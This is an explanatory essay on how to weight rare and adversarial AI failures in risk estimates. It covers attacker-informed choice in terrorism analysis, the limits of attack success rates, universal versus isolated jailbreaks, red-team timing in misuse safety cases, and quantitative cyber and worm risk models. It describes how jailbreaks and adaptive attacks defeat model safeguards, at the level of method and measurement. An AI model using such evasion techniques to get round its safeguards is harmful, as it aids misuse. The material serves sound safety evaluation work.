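Keeping the estimates secret doesn't solve the problem. In Brown and Cox's main example, the attacker never sees the defender's analysis, and the defender's estimates of success are correct.

The attacker can carry out only one of two attacks, A or B, for example on two port cities. Both sides know that attack A would succeed with probability 0.3 and attack B with probability 0.6. A successful attack on an undefended city kills 1 million people. The defender can spend the whole budget on one city, which reduces the deaths from a successful attack there to 100,000, or split it, which reduces the deaths in either city to 200,000. Neither option changes the chance that an attack succeeds. The attacker cares only about succeeding.

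A conventional analyst predicts attack B because it is more likely to work, and recommends spending everything on defending against it. This is the right advice if the attacker knows no more than the defender, because defending only against B then saves an expected 540,000 lives (0.6 × 900,000), while splitting the defence saves 480,000 (0.6 × 800,000).

Now suppose the attacker can first find out whether attack B would work. With probability 0.6, the attacker learns that it would, and goes ahead. With probability 0.4, the attacker learns that it wouldn't, and tries attack A instead, which succeeds with probability 0.3. Defending only B still saves 540,000 expected lives, since it does nothing for the other city. Splitting the defence saves

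0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000.

The analyst mistakenly predicted the attacker's choice from what the defender knew, but the attacker would learn more before choosing. Research matters only if it can change that choice. If the attacker could only refine the estimated chance for B to 0.4 or 0.8, and for A to 0.25 or 0.35, the attacker would prefer B whatever the results, and defending only B would be right again.

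Splitting the defence saves an expected 36,000 lives here, which is a modest gain. The gain would be much larger if the attacker wanted to kill as many people as possible and could see the defences. If everything were spent on B, that attacker would switch to A, even without any research, and kill an expected 300,000 people. If the defence were split, the attacker would do best to choose B and would kill an expected 120,000.

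### Preparing for several possible attackers

Brown and Cox recommend that the defender list all the attack probabilities that fit the known facts, rather than guess what the attacker knows. They call this list an uncertainty set. The defender then applies a minimax rule, finding the largest expected loss in the set for each defence and choosing the defence for which that loss is smallest.

In the example, the attacker may be able to do useful research on neither attack, on B alone, or on both. The probability of attack A is then 0, 0.4 or 0.3, and the probability of attack B is 1, 0.6 or 0.42. The last pair assumes that an attacker who finds that both would work picks A, and that one who finds that neither would work stays at home. The expected deaths are:

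| Attacker can research | All spent on A | All spent on B | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 600,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| B only | 612,000 | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Both | 450,000 | 342,000 | 144,000 |
| Largest expected loss | 612,000 | 342,000 | 144,000 |

The minimax rule selects the split defence. If the attacker turns out to know nothing extra, splitting leads to 60,000 more expected deaths than defending B alone. The defender accepts this to avoid a much bigger loss against a better-informed attacker.

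The rule covers the whole range between the two weights defined at the start. If the uncertainty set contains a single probability distribution, minimizing the largest expected loss is the same as minimizing ordinary expected loss. If it contains every distribution over the inputs an attacker can reach, the worst distribution puts all its probability on the most damaging input, so the expected loss equals the worst case, W. Most real sets would lie between these extremes, depending on how much the defender knows.

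### When the record of attacks misleads

A defender who relies on counts of past attacks instead can be misled. Brown and Cox show how with an invented set of records that doesn't distinguish elite attackers from ordinary members.

| Successful attacks | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
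| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

For each group, attack B is roughly twice as likely to succeed as attack A. Attack A has the better overall record only because the elite nearly always chose it. A defender who sees only the bottom row, where A seems four times as likely to succeed, will strengthen the defences against A. If the new defences push attackers from A to B, the success rate of each group will roughly double.

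Similarly, a jailbreak technique that mainly amateurs use could look weak in a chatbot's logs, and a developer who neglected it for that reason would underestimate what a skilled person could do with it.

### The dispute over likelihoods

Brown and Cox were answering Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, who had defended the formula in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010). Ezell and his colleagues consider expected consequences a useful first indicator of terrorism risk. They argue that every probability depends on what the person estimating it knows, for terrorism just as for floods or machinery.

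Likelihoods are useful in practice because no government can protect everything. An official who gives one port more money than another has already judged, at least roughly, where an attack is more likely or would do more damage. Leaving likelihood out of the calculation only hides that judgement. The National Research Council's committee describes how the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which awards preparedness grants to states and cities, came close to leaving it out. The agency set vulnerability to 1 for every applicant and gave threat a weight of only 10% or 20%. The committee found that, to a first approximation, the agency was ranking places by population.

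Ezell and Collins also wrote to the journal in response to Brown and Cox. They said that intelligence analysts obviously consider what terrorists know when estimating the probability of an attack. They added that toy examples don't prove that the proposed alternatives would work on real terrorism problems.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, replied that analysts can't take account of facts that only the attacker knows, and that a toy example can refute a general claim because one counterexample is enough. They also cited an evaluation of a crisis-forecasting system from DARPA, the US military's research agency. Simple models that relied heavily on the previous period's outcome came close to the system's target of 80% accuracy. But a model that only repeats the last outcome misses the start of every new conflict and the end of every old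 one. Similarly, a forecast of jailbreaks based on last year's logs could score well and still miss the first appearance of a new attack.

Brown and Cox are right that a defender shouldn't rely on one number to predict what an informed opponent will choose, but they haven't shown that a defender can do without likelihoods. Their own example starts with success probabilities of 0.3 and 0.6, and deciding which attackers belong in the uncertainty set is partly a judgement about who is likely to exist. Invented examples also can't show how often the formula gives bad advice in practice, or how bad that advice is.

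### One jailbreak for every request

Attackers of language models have more chances to learn than terrorists do. Someone who attacks a port may get a single attempt and go to prison for it, while a chatbot user can read a refusal and try again within seconds, usually risking no more than their account. Defences that look strong against a fixed list of attacks often fail against attackers who adapt to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to break 12 published defences. Their success rate was above 90% against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

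The kind of jailbreak matters as well as the number. Suppose a search finds 5,000 isolated jailbreaks, each of which gets the answer to one harmful question, and one universal jailbreak, which defeats the safeguards for almost any harmful request. The universal jailbreak is only one of 5,001 findings, and its natural frequency may be as close to zero as that of the others, but it could easily be the most dangerous.

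A universal jailbreak is more useful to an attacker than an isolated one because a serious crime may require answers to many questions. Someone trying to make a biological weapon would have to ask about materials, equipment and methods, and then about whatever went wrong. Suppose they need 20 answers and have an even chance of finding an isolated jailbreak for each, independently of the rest. The chance of getting all 20 is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. A universal jailbreak could supply all of them, including answers to questions the attacker didn't foresee. It is also easy to pass on, because the person who receives it doesn't need to be good at finding jailbreaks.

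An attacker relying on isolated jailbreaks has better odds in practice than this calculation suggests, since they can try other wordings after a failure. A universal jailbreak also isn't always catastrophic, because the model's answers may be wrong or no more useful than a library book. A developer who learns of the method might be able to block it with one repair, whereas 5,000 isolated jailbreaks could need many repairs if they have different causes.

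### Why the attack success rate is not a worst case

Since testers measure the attack success rate with deliberate attacks, it is easy to take it for a worst-case figure. In fact, as Chouldechova and colleagues explain, it is an average over the harmful goals that the tester chose to include. If D(g) is the share of the test devoted to goal g, and a(g) is the chance that the attack achieves that goal, the rate estimates

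Σ D(g) · a(g), summed over every goal g.

This has the same form as the natural failure probability, but it replaces the natural distribution with D, the tester's selection of goals. D does not describe what ordinary users ask or what the most dangerous attacker would ask.

An average can rank models in the opposite order from the worst case. Suppose one model complies with 1 request out of 100, and that request is for instructions to make a nerve agent. Another complies with 20, all for insulting poems. The first model has the lower attack success rate, 1% compared with 20%, but its worst failure is far more harmful.

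Test sets contain requests of very unequal importance. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests and found one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that only one of the set's ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy if a model complied. A high attack success rate on such requests is weak evidence of danger.

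The rate also depends on the attack's settings, which the attacker can vary in most automated attacks. Researchers often publish the result for only one combination of settings. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) ran one family of attacks with 36 combinations on three small open models, using the same 100 harmful requests each time.

| Model | Average over all settings | Best single setting | Requests on which at least one setting worked |
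|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7.1% | 52% | 85% |
| Mistral-7B | 15.9% | 81% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.7% | 17% | 43% |

For Mistral-7B, the best setting did five times as well as the average one, so publishing only the best result would exaggerate how well the attack typically works. It would also understate the danger from a persistent attacker, who could try all 36 settings and succeed on every request. The settings combined are therefore universal for that test set, although no single setting is. Maple and colleagues recommend publishing the last column, which they call union coverage, along with the usual rate. Union coverage is closer to what an attacker could achieve, but it is only a lower limit, because an untested setting might succeed where the others failed.

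The number of attempts can reverse a comparison between attacks. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight attacks on three small open models with 50 requests. On one model, one attack succeeded on 64% of requests and another on 32%. After the team changed the number and arrangement of each attack's attempts, the first succeeded on 16% and the second on 66%. Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar flaw in a published comparison. It reported a success rate of 89% for its authors' own method and 31% for a rival, but it used the most promising of 392 replies for the first and a single reply for the second.

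An attacker may not need a jailbreak. Nguyen and colleagues gave Llama 2 the 50 requests in their original wording, and it complied with none of them on the first try. When they asked each question 100 times, a language model judge found at least one harmful answer for half the requests. One of the researchers read the answers and put the figure at about 42%. The single-try rate therefore greatly overstates how well the model resists an attacker who has time to repeat a question.

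Mistakes by the judge can push the rate up as well as down. One of the eight attacks in the same experiments had the highest success rate, 96%, when the team counted every reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, but the lowest, 2.7%, when a language model checked whether the reply actually helped. Many of the supposed successes only restated the request. Repeated attempts make a false success more likely. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one out of 100 harmless replies more than 99% of the time. A high success rate after many attempts may therefore reflect attacks that eventually worked or errors by the judge, and someone has to read the replies to find out which.

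### An attacker with limits

The main objection to worst-case weighting is that an attacker without limits defeats every system. Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can retrain the model until it stops refusing. W is then the same for every model that knows how to do the same damage, so it is of little help in choosing between safeguards, as it was with driving programs.

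Security engineers say the attacker should have limits, which testers should set before the test begins. Cryptographers have long worked this way. They typically define security against all attackers whose computing power fits a stated assumption, as Nasr and colleagues explain. Within that limit, they assume the worst rather than asking which attacks are likely.

The nuclear industry applies this approach to physical security through the design basis threat. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes the attackers a power plant must be able to defeat, including their training, weapons, vehicles and possible help from an insider. It publishes the general description but keeps the details secret. The plant's owner designs defences against that force, and the commission tests them with mock attacks. The owner doesn't have to defend the plant against a much stronger force, such as an army,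 and nobody has to estimate the probability of an attack on a particular plant in a given year.

For a language model, the limits might allow a skilled person 100 hours with the public chatbot but no access to the weights. The tester looks for the most damaging answer that person could get. If one assistant gives usable weapons instructions within those limits and another doesn't, the second ranks as safer, even though someone who stole the weights could defeat both assistants' safeguards. Setting the limits in advance also prevents a developer from declaring an attack unrealistic after it has succeeded.

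Choosing the limits still requires a judgement about likelihood. When the commission revised its rules in 2007, it excluded attacks by aircraft from the design basis threat and left them mainly to the government, although such attacks were still possible. Engineers also disagree about how strong an attacker to assume. Nasr and colleagues deliberately give theirs a great deal of computing power, and they don't consider a defence secure if a cluster of processors can break it in 24 hours. The same defence might stop a lone criminal with only a laptop. But it is easier to judge whether such a criminal or a well-funded group is likely to attack than to estimate the probability of every prompt, because the judgement concerns people and their resources.

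Under a fixed limit of 100 hours, a jailbreak that takes ten minutes and one that takes 99 hours both count as failures, but one that takes 101 hours doesn't. Testers can avoid this cut-off by recording how much time, money and skill each attack requires.

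## The case for estimating what an attack costs and who would pay

Testers who record how much effort an attack takes can use the figure to estimate how often the attack will happen. They can then return to expected harm, with the expected number of successful attacks in place of the natural frequency. That number depends on how much effort an attack takes and how many people would spend it:

expected harm per year = N × P(T ≥ c) × h,

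where N is the number of people who would like to cause the failure in a given year, c is the effort it takes, T is the most effort a given person would spend, and h is the damage. The formula assumes that everyone who spends enough effort succeeds once.

Failure B in the earlier example does 10,000 units of harm each time it happens. Suppose causing it takes 50 hours of work, 200 people a year would like to cause it, and 5% of them would put in the time. That gives 10 successes and 100,000 units of harm a year, a hundred times as much as the common failure A. By chance alone, B would cause only 0.01 units a year.

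If stronger safeguards make the attack so laborious that only 0.1% of the 200 would persist, expected successes fall to 0.2 a year, or one every five years, and expected harm falls to 2,000 units. The worst case, W, remains 10,000 units because a patient enough attacker can still succeed. A developer who looked only at W would therefore see no benefit from the safeguards, even though they cut expected harm by 98%.

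### Timing the red team

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes how a developer could estimate these quantities. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. The one in this paper concerns a hypothetical assistant that could help people cause large-scale harm without safeguards. The attackers are novices, meaning individuals with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.

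Experts on the threat first write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask. The developer then pays a red team, people hired to break the safeguards, to get those requests answered. Team members may reword a request, split it into parts or start with whichever request looks easiest. They may also search the internet and black markets for jailbreaks, as a real attacker could. A grader scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means the answer is as helpful as the one the assistant would give without safeguards.

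For each team member, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent evading safeguards. If someone has to find a new jailbreak for every request, the line rises steadily. If someone finds a universal jailbreak after 40 hours, the line is flat for 40 hours and then rises steeply. Their attack success rates would be the same if both eventually got every request answered.

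Account bans need a separate test, because a red team that kept losing its accounts would spend little time looking for jailbreaks. So the developer tells team members when they would have been banned and adds a time penalty for each ban. To set the penalty, a second red team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and experts adjust that estimate for illegal methods the team can't try. If a new account takes two days to obtain, the developer adds ten days to the curve of someone who would have been banned five times.

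The hypothetical developer also retrains its safeguards every 24 hours on jailbreaks it has discovered. In the test, it retrains after every three fulfilled requests if that comes sooner, because the experts judge that a novice can't use more than three answers a day. If it retrained only every 24 hours, a tester with a universal jailbreak could get the whole set of requests answered before the first update, which would exaggerate how much the jailbreak helps a real attacker. Finally, the developer combines the curves into a smooth trend showing how long it takes to get any number of answers.

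### From hours to harm

Jailbreaking is only part of the effort an attack takes. Clymer and colleagues therefore use a time-cost curve, which gives a novice's chance of success for each amount of time spent on the whole attempt. Experts draw one curve for a world without the assistant and another for a world where the assistant has no safeguards. They also estimate how long novices would keep trying. Clymer and colleagues call this the willingness-to-pay distribution, although it measures time rather than money.

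The curve for the assistant with safeguards follows from the red team's results. Suppose a novice makes Q requests a day, and evading the safeguards for r requests takes E(r) days. Then

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q).

The novice reaches the same chance of success as before, but E(r) days later. If 30 days with the unguarded assistant would give a 5% chance, and getting the same answers past the safeguards takes another 60 days, the novice now needs 90 days to reach a 5% chance.

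The yearly risk in each world is the number of attempts, a, times the damage per success, D, times the average chance of success:

R = a · D · Σ f(t) · p(t), summed over every length of time t,

where f(t) is the share of novices who would spend time t. (The original uses an integral, because time is continuous.) The last step is to subtract the risk without the assistant from the risk with it. The following invented figures show how the calculation works if safeguards triple the time an attempt takes.

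| Novice gives up after | Share of novices | Chance of success without the assistant | With the unguarded assistant | With the guarded assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 70% | 0% | 5% | 1% |
| 3 months | 25% | 1% | 20% | 5% |
| 12 months | 5% | 10% | 50% | 25% |
| Average, weighted by share | | 0.75% | 11% | 3.2% |

With 20 attempts a year and 10,000 units of damage per success, the yearly risk is 1,500 units without the assistant, 22,000 with the unguarded assistant and 6,400 with the guarded one. Releasing the assistant would therefore add 4,900 units a year if it is guarded and 20,500 if it is not.

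The subtraction matters because some attackers would succeed without the assistant. In the calculation for failure B, if four of the ten successful attackers could have got the same help from a library, the assistant is responsible for 60,000 units of harm rather than 100,000.

Clymer and colleagues also simulate a case where someone publishes a universal jailbreak after the assistant's release and the safeguards stop working altogether. With their example settings, the risk passes the permitted limit after three months, because novices need a long time to complete an attempt. A developer who can repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month would act in time, but would be too slow if the harm took only a few days to bring about.

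### What the argument takes for granted

The calculation rests on six assumptions. Novices can succeed only if they spend at least two weeks on an attempt. The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over time. Each attempt is independent of the others. The assistant affects the risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. Novices make the same requests, in the same order, as they would if there were no safeguards. They also aim for a fixed number of answers a day and gain nothing from extra ones.

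Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of these assumptions are false, but say that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. This is harder for some than for others. A jailbreak that becomes famous could inspire new attempts and help many attackers at once, so the number of attempts would not be fixed and the attempts would not be independent. A novice stuck on one request could look up that answer elsewhere and use the assistant for the rest, which would take less time than the model predicts. The red team's rules partly offset this, because its members can choose the easiest requests, while a real attacker needs particular answers.

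The wider safety case needs further assumptions. The test requests must represent what attackers would ask, and the assistant must behave in the test as it does in use. The red team must be at least as skilled and well equipped as the novices. Its members must also want to succeed, so the developer pays them for breaking the safeguards and doesn't give them shares in the company. Experts must confirm that the assistant adds no serious risk in other ways, for example by helping skilled attackers. The method works poorly where a few answers are enough to do great damage. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and they haven't applied it to a real assistant.

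### Nine kinds of cyberattack

AI companies mostly don't estimate harm when they decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reviews the companies' published limits for cyberattacks and finds that many depend only on what a model can do, such as discovering unknown software flaws. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) argues for estimating the harm itself, so that companies and regulators can compare it with a fixed limit. It cites US aviation rules, under which failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

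The organisation SaferAI applied this method to cybercrime in December 2025. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. In each one, the expected damage per year is

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

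Modest help from AI at each stage of an attack can multiply into a large increase in damage. Suppose 100 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raised each of these four numbers by half, the damage would be about five times as high (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1).

The team divided an attack's chance of success into steps, such as gaining entry to a network and then moving between its computers. They assumed an attacker must complete every step, so the attack's chance of success is the product of the chances for each step, given success in the step before. They took the starting values, for attackers without useful AI, from threat reports, past cases and expert reviewers.

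To estimate how AI would change each value, the team asked estimators to suppose that attackers had an AI system able to solve test problems up to a given difficulty. The problems came from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of real software flaws. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, nine cybersecurity experts made estimates, discussed them and then revised them. For the other scenarios, the team instructed the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different experts.

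Each estimator gave a best guess and a plausible range for every factor. A Monte Carlo simulation then repeatedly picked an estimator, drew a random value from that person's range for each factor, and multiplied the values together. The result is a spread of possible damage figures, which shows how uncertain the total is.

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected damage was higher with the best AI of late 2025 than without AI. The largest proportional increase was in phishing by amateurs. Damage rose further for a future AI able to solve all the test problems. No single factor explained the increases across the scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the main factor.

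The estimated damage fell in the other two scenarios, ransomware attacks on large companies and espionage by leading states. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the language model's prediction that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. They also found that its ranges were narrower and more symmetrical than those in the starting estimates, which lowered the averages. In the scenario that both the experts and the model estimated, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The experts predicted a much larger increase in total damage than the model did, more than ten times as large in some comparisons.

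Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. They also model attackers as having full use of the AI, either by bypassing its safeguards or by running their own modified copy. They suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets this access. Red-team curves like those of Clymer and colleagues could supply this factor, because they show how much access an attacker can get in a given amount of time.

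### Who would release a worm

Willingness to attack is the hardest part of the calculation to observe. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026), Halstead and Righetti, researchers at the AI policy research organisation GovAI, estimated it for worms that encrypt, corrupt or erase data. A worm is a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself.

The history of worms suggests that people attack more often when attacking is easier. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands or millions of machines. Software companies then improved their security, and major worms became rare. In April 2017, a group leaked powerful hacking tools that the US National Security Agency had developed. Within two months, North Korea had used them in the worm WannaCry and Russia had used them in NotPetya. Halstead and Righetti estimate that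 WannaCry did about $1 billion of damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. The damage records for early worms are unreliable, and two attacks by states don't show what lone hackers would do with the same tools. But the pattern fits the idea that many people were willing to attack and lacked only the means.

Halstead and Righetti say the main obstacle is developing what they call an elite exploit, which is code that breaks into widely used software without the victim clicking on anything and lets the attacker run programs there with extensive powers. They divide attackers into five classes. For each class, they multiply the chance that it could launch such a worm within a year (its capability) by the chance that at least one member would do so if able (its willingness). If the product were 10% for one class and 20% for another, the chance of at least one attack would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%.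 They then multiply the combined chance by the damage to get the expected damage from the first major worm of the year.

They compared their estimates of willingness with those of cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The table gives the median for each group.

| Class of attacker | Halstead and Righetti | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
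| Hobbyist hackers | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| Individual professional hackers | 85% | 85% | 99% |
| Teams of about 10 experienced hackers | 4% | 60% | 90% |
| State teams of about 100 | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| State teams of about 1,000 | 3% | 35% | 5% |

The attackers most likely to want to release a worm are generally the least capable. One reason is that there are so many of them that even a very unusual motive will probably occur in someone. Respondents estimated that there are about a million hobbyist hackers and 10,000 to 100,000 individual professionals. Criminal groups and states also have more to lose, since a worm can provoke a strong response or spread back to its makers' country. A high cost of attack therefore keeps out many of the people most inclined to cause indiscriminate damage.

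In the survey's next scenario, AI enabled a quarter of individual professional hackers to develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. Anyone could download the AI, and it had no safeguards. According to the model, this would add roughly $1–10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm. Asked directly about 2026, the median expert put the chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage at 41%, about 3.5 times the figure without the new ability. The median superforecaster put it at 15%, three times the figure without it.

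Respondents also forecast the total damage from all such worms in 2026. The median expert's figure rose from $15 billion to $67 billion, and the median superforecaster's rose from $10 billion to $33 billion. Halstead and Righetti consider the lower figures implausible because they are about ten times the historical average of $1 billion a year. They trust their other estimates more.

The sample was small, with 21 respondents in the first round and 17 in the second. Only four of those 17 were experts, and the experts' estimates of willingness come from those four. The survey also ended in January 2026, before Anthropic's Claude Mythos model dramatically improved AI's ability to write exploits. The median expert expected AI to reach the level in the scenario in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now think both dates look too late.

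Respondents generally expected safeguards to reduce the risk, but mostly by stopping low-skilled attackers. They thought more capable groups could get around the safeguards or steal the model.

### Computation and ease of execution

Estimating how many people would attack is difficult, so some researchers measure only the cost. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) counts the computation an attack needs, which is easy to record and allows a fair comparison between automated attacks that would otherwise get different numbers of attempts. Computation is a good measure of cost if the attacker's main expense is running a search program, but not if a skilled person finds the jailbreak by hand, which may take 50 hours of work and almost no computation. Estimating frequency from computation also requires an estimate of who the attackers are, because a search that costs $200 may be too expensive for a bored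 teenager but trivial for a criminal gang.

*Expected Harm* (2026) multiplies severity by ease of execution, which accounts for the effort and resources an attacker still needs after the model has answered. Instructions for a fraudulent email can be used immediately, while instructions for a nerve agent are useless to someone without chemicals, equipment and practice. Two jailbreaks that take equally long to find can therefore lead to very different numbers of completed crimes.

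The measures cover different stages of an attack, and an easy stage doesn't make up for an impossible one. Few people will carry out an attack if either the jailbreak or the plan it supports takes a year, even if the other takes only an hour. The time-cost curve of Clymer and colleagues includes both stages, but it needs many more estimates.

### Two standards for the same car

Car makers already weight accidents and attacks differently. Engineers rate exposure under ISO 26262, but under ISO/SAE 21434, the industry's cybersecurity standard, they rate attack feasibility, meaning how easily someone could carry out a given attack. They combine feasibility with the severity of the consequences to get a risk value from 1 to 5.

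One method in the standard assigns points for the time, expertise and equipment an attack requires, how secret the necessary information is, and how much opportunity the attacker has to reach the car. Suppose an attack takes an expert up to a month (4 points for time and 6 for expertise) and requires restricted information (3), specialised equipment (4) and access to the car that is moderately difficult to get (4). The total is 21, which gives a feasibility of "low". If the expert then publishes simple instructions that let an amateur repeat the attack in a day, the points for time, expertise and information fall to zero. The total drops to 8 and the feasibility rises to "high", although the flaw and the damage it can do have not changed.

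A fault that makes a car brake hard for no reason shows why the industry needs both ratings. If a faulty sensor causes the braking, the danger depends on how often the car is travelling fast with other vehicles close behind. A hacker who can trigger the braking remotely can wait for those conditions, so their rarity offers little protection. The driver then depends on the car's electronics being hard to break into.

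Attack feasibility, however, measures how hard an attack is to carry out, not how many people would attempt it. Two equally feasible attacks can have very different frequencies if one lets attackers steal the car and the other only lets them change the radio station. To get an expected number of attacks, engineers would also have to estimate motive.

### Guessed inputs

Nobody has counted the people who would like to cause a disaster with a chatbot or recorded how long they would persist, so experts have to guess, and their guesses differ widely. In GovAI's survey, median estimates of ten-person hacking teams' willingness ranged from 4% to 90%, depending on who was asked. Multiplying several such guesses can give a precise-looking answer that is wrong by a factor of a hundred.

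Even a wide range of estimates can show which failure is worse. Suppose estimates of the number of people who want to cause failure B run from 20 to 2,000, and estimates of the share who would spend 50 hours run from 1% to 25%. The expected harm is then between 2,000 and 5 million units a year. Failure A causes 1,000 units, so B is worse whichever estimates are right. If only 0.1% would persist against the stronger safeguards, the range is 200 to 20,000 units. The ranking then depends on how many people want to cause B, so the developer should investigate that number.

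Analysts can also respond to uncertainty by choosing a cautious value for every input, but the caution multiplies too. Doubling each of five factors to be safe makes the result 32 times too high. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative evaluations could "cry wolf" and burden companies for no good reason.

The inputs also affect one another, which was Cox's complaint about the formula for terrorism risk. A profitable attack attracts more attackers, and victims who lose money improve their defences. SaferAI's models hold defences constant and omit these reactions. Red teams avoid part of the problem because they respond to the safeguards they encounter and look for the cheapest way through. Their measurements therefore describe the cost of an attack better than an expert's guess would, but they do not measure how many people want to attack.

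Damage is hard to estimate for a different reason. Murray and colleagues note that a few catastrophic attacks may account for much of the expected harm, and that people have trouble allowing for such extremes when they give an average.

### Scores that are not quantities

Many analysts avoid guessing numbers by using scores, for example from 1 to 5 for severity and for ease of attack. Multiplying such scores can produce the wrong ranking, because a score of 4 doesn't mean twice as much as a score of 2.

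Suppose each step on either scale is a tenfold increase. A severity of 1 means 1 unit of harm and a severity of 5 means 10,000 units. An ease of 1 means one successful attack a year and an ease of 3 means 100.

| | Severity score | Ease score | Product of scores | Actual harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack X | 5 | 1 | 5 | 10,000 units |
| Attack Y | 2 | 3 | 6 | 1,000 units |

Multiplying the scores makes Y look slightly worse, although X does ten times as much harm. Adding them gives the right order here, 6 for X and 5 for Y, because adding scores is equivalent to multiplying the quantities they represent when each step on the scale is the same multiple of the one before. Real scales rarely meet that condition. In the points system of ISO/SAE 21434, an attack that takes up to a month gets 4 points for time and one that takes up to six months gets 17, so a sixfold increase in time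 adds more points than the difference between an amateur and a team of experts.

Scores are still useful for sorting failures into rough groups. They can't show that one failure should get three times the budget of another, or that total risk is below a limit. Those claims require quantities such as hours, attackers per year and dollars, with a stated range for each.

### Attackers who will pay any price

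Safeguards that make an attack harder don't deter someone who will do whatever it takes. Suppose one of the 200 people who want to cause failure B is that determined and has the means. The share who persist then can't fall below 0.5%, however hard the attack becomes. Expected harm is therefore at least 10,000 units a year, five times the figure that the stronger safeguards seemed to achieve. That minimum equals the worst case, W, because one certain success does that much damage. For such an attacker, estimating willingness adds nothing to worst-case weighting.

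Clymer and colleagues limit their safety case to novices with less than $30,000, which excludes these attackers. This makes the estimates more manageable, but they cover only part of the risk. The risk from a wealthy terrorist group could be high even if the risk from novices is low.

Subtracting the risk without the assistant removes some of the difficulty. A state with its own weapons laboratories could probably do the damage without a chatbot's help, so the subtraction largely cancels out its attacks. The harm from a group that has money and patience but lacks expertise remains, because that group gains most from the assistant. Such a group won't give up after 50 hours, or 5,000, so a developer worried about it has to ask whether it could succeed at all within its resources. The developer can answer that question with a threat model that has fixed limits.

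## Whether a rare failure stays rare when people look for it

A failure's natural frequency limits how hard an attacker has to work, because the attacker can always type what ordinary users type until the failure occurs. A failure that occurs in one conversation out of ten is therefore easy for anybody to cause. It is harder to judge how much work a rare failure would take, since an attacker might need about a million tries, or only ten, to cause a failure that occurs once in a million conversations.

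### Repetition

Suppose each try produces the failure with probability p, and the tries are independent. The chance of getting the failure at least once in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A one-in-a-million failure therefore has a 63% chance of appearing in a million tries and a 95% chance of appearing in three million. A service that holds a billion conversations a year reaches a million in about nine hours, so this failure would occur two or three times a day without any attacker. An attacker whose program sends one message a second would need about 12 days to make a million tries, if nobody blocked the account. The same program would need about 30 million years to find Failure B from the earlier example, which occurs by chance once in 10¹⁵ conversations.

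A failure can be rare in ordinary use because few people raise the subject that triggers it, but an attacker can raise that subject every time. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 concerns a certain toxin, and the model gives a dangerous answer in one out of ten of those. The natural frequency is one in a million, but someone who asks only about the toxin will succeed after about ten tries on average.

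### Forecasting the most effective query

OpenAI's replays of about 200,000 conversations could not measure failures rarer than one message in 200,000. To study rarer failures, Jones and colleagues measure each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that it causes a failure. This probability can be above zero even if the model refuses the query every time in a test. The researchers use the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to forecast three quantities for a much larger number of queries, n.

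| Quantity | Definition |
|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | The highest elicitation probability among the n queries |
| Behaviour frequency | The share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 0.5 |
| Aggregate risk | The chance of at least one bad output if each of the n queries is sent once |

The chance of at least one failure across many queries can be high even when the riskiest single query is unlikely to fail. If each of 100,000 queries has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a bad answer, no single query is much use to an attacker, but sending them all gives a 63% chance of at least one bad answer.

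To make a forecast, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which puts very small and fairly large probabilities on one usable scale. They plot the ten highest scores against their rarity, with rarity on a logarithmic scale. In a test with 1,000 queries, the highest score stands for one query in 1,000 and the tenth highest for one in 100. The ten points tend to lie near a straight line, and extending that line gives the highest score to expect among 10,000 or 100,000 queries.

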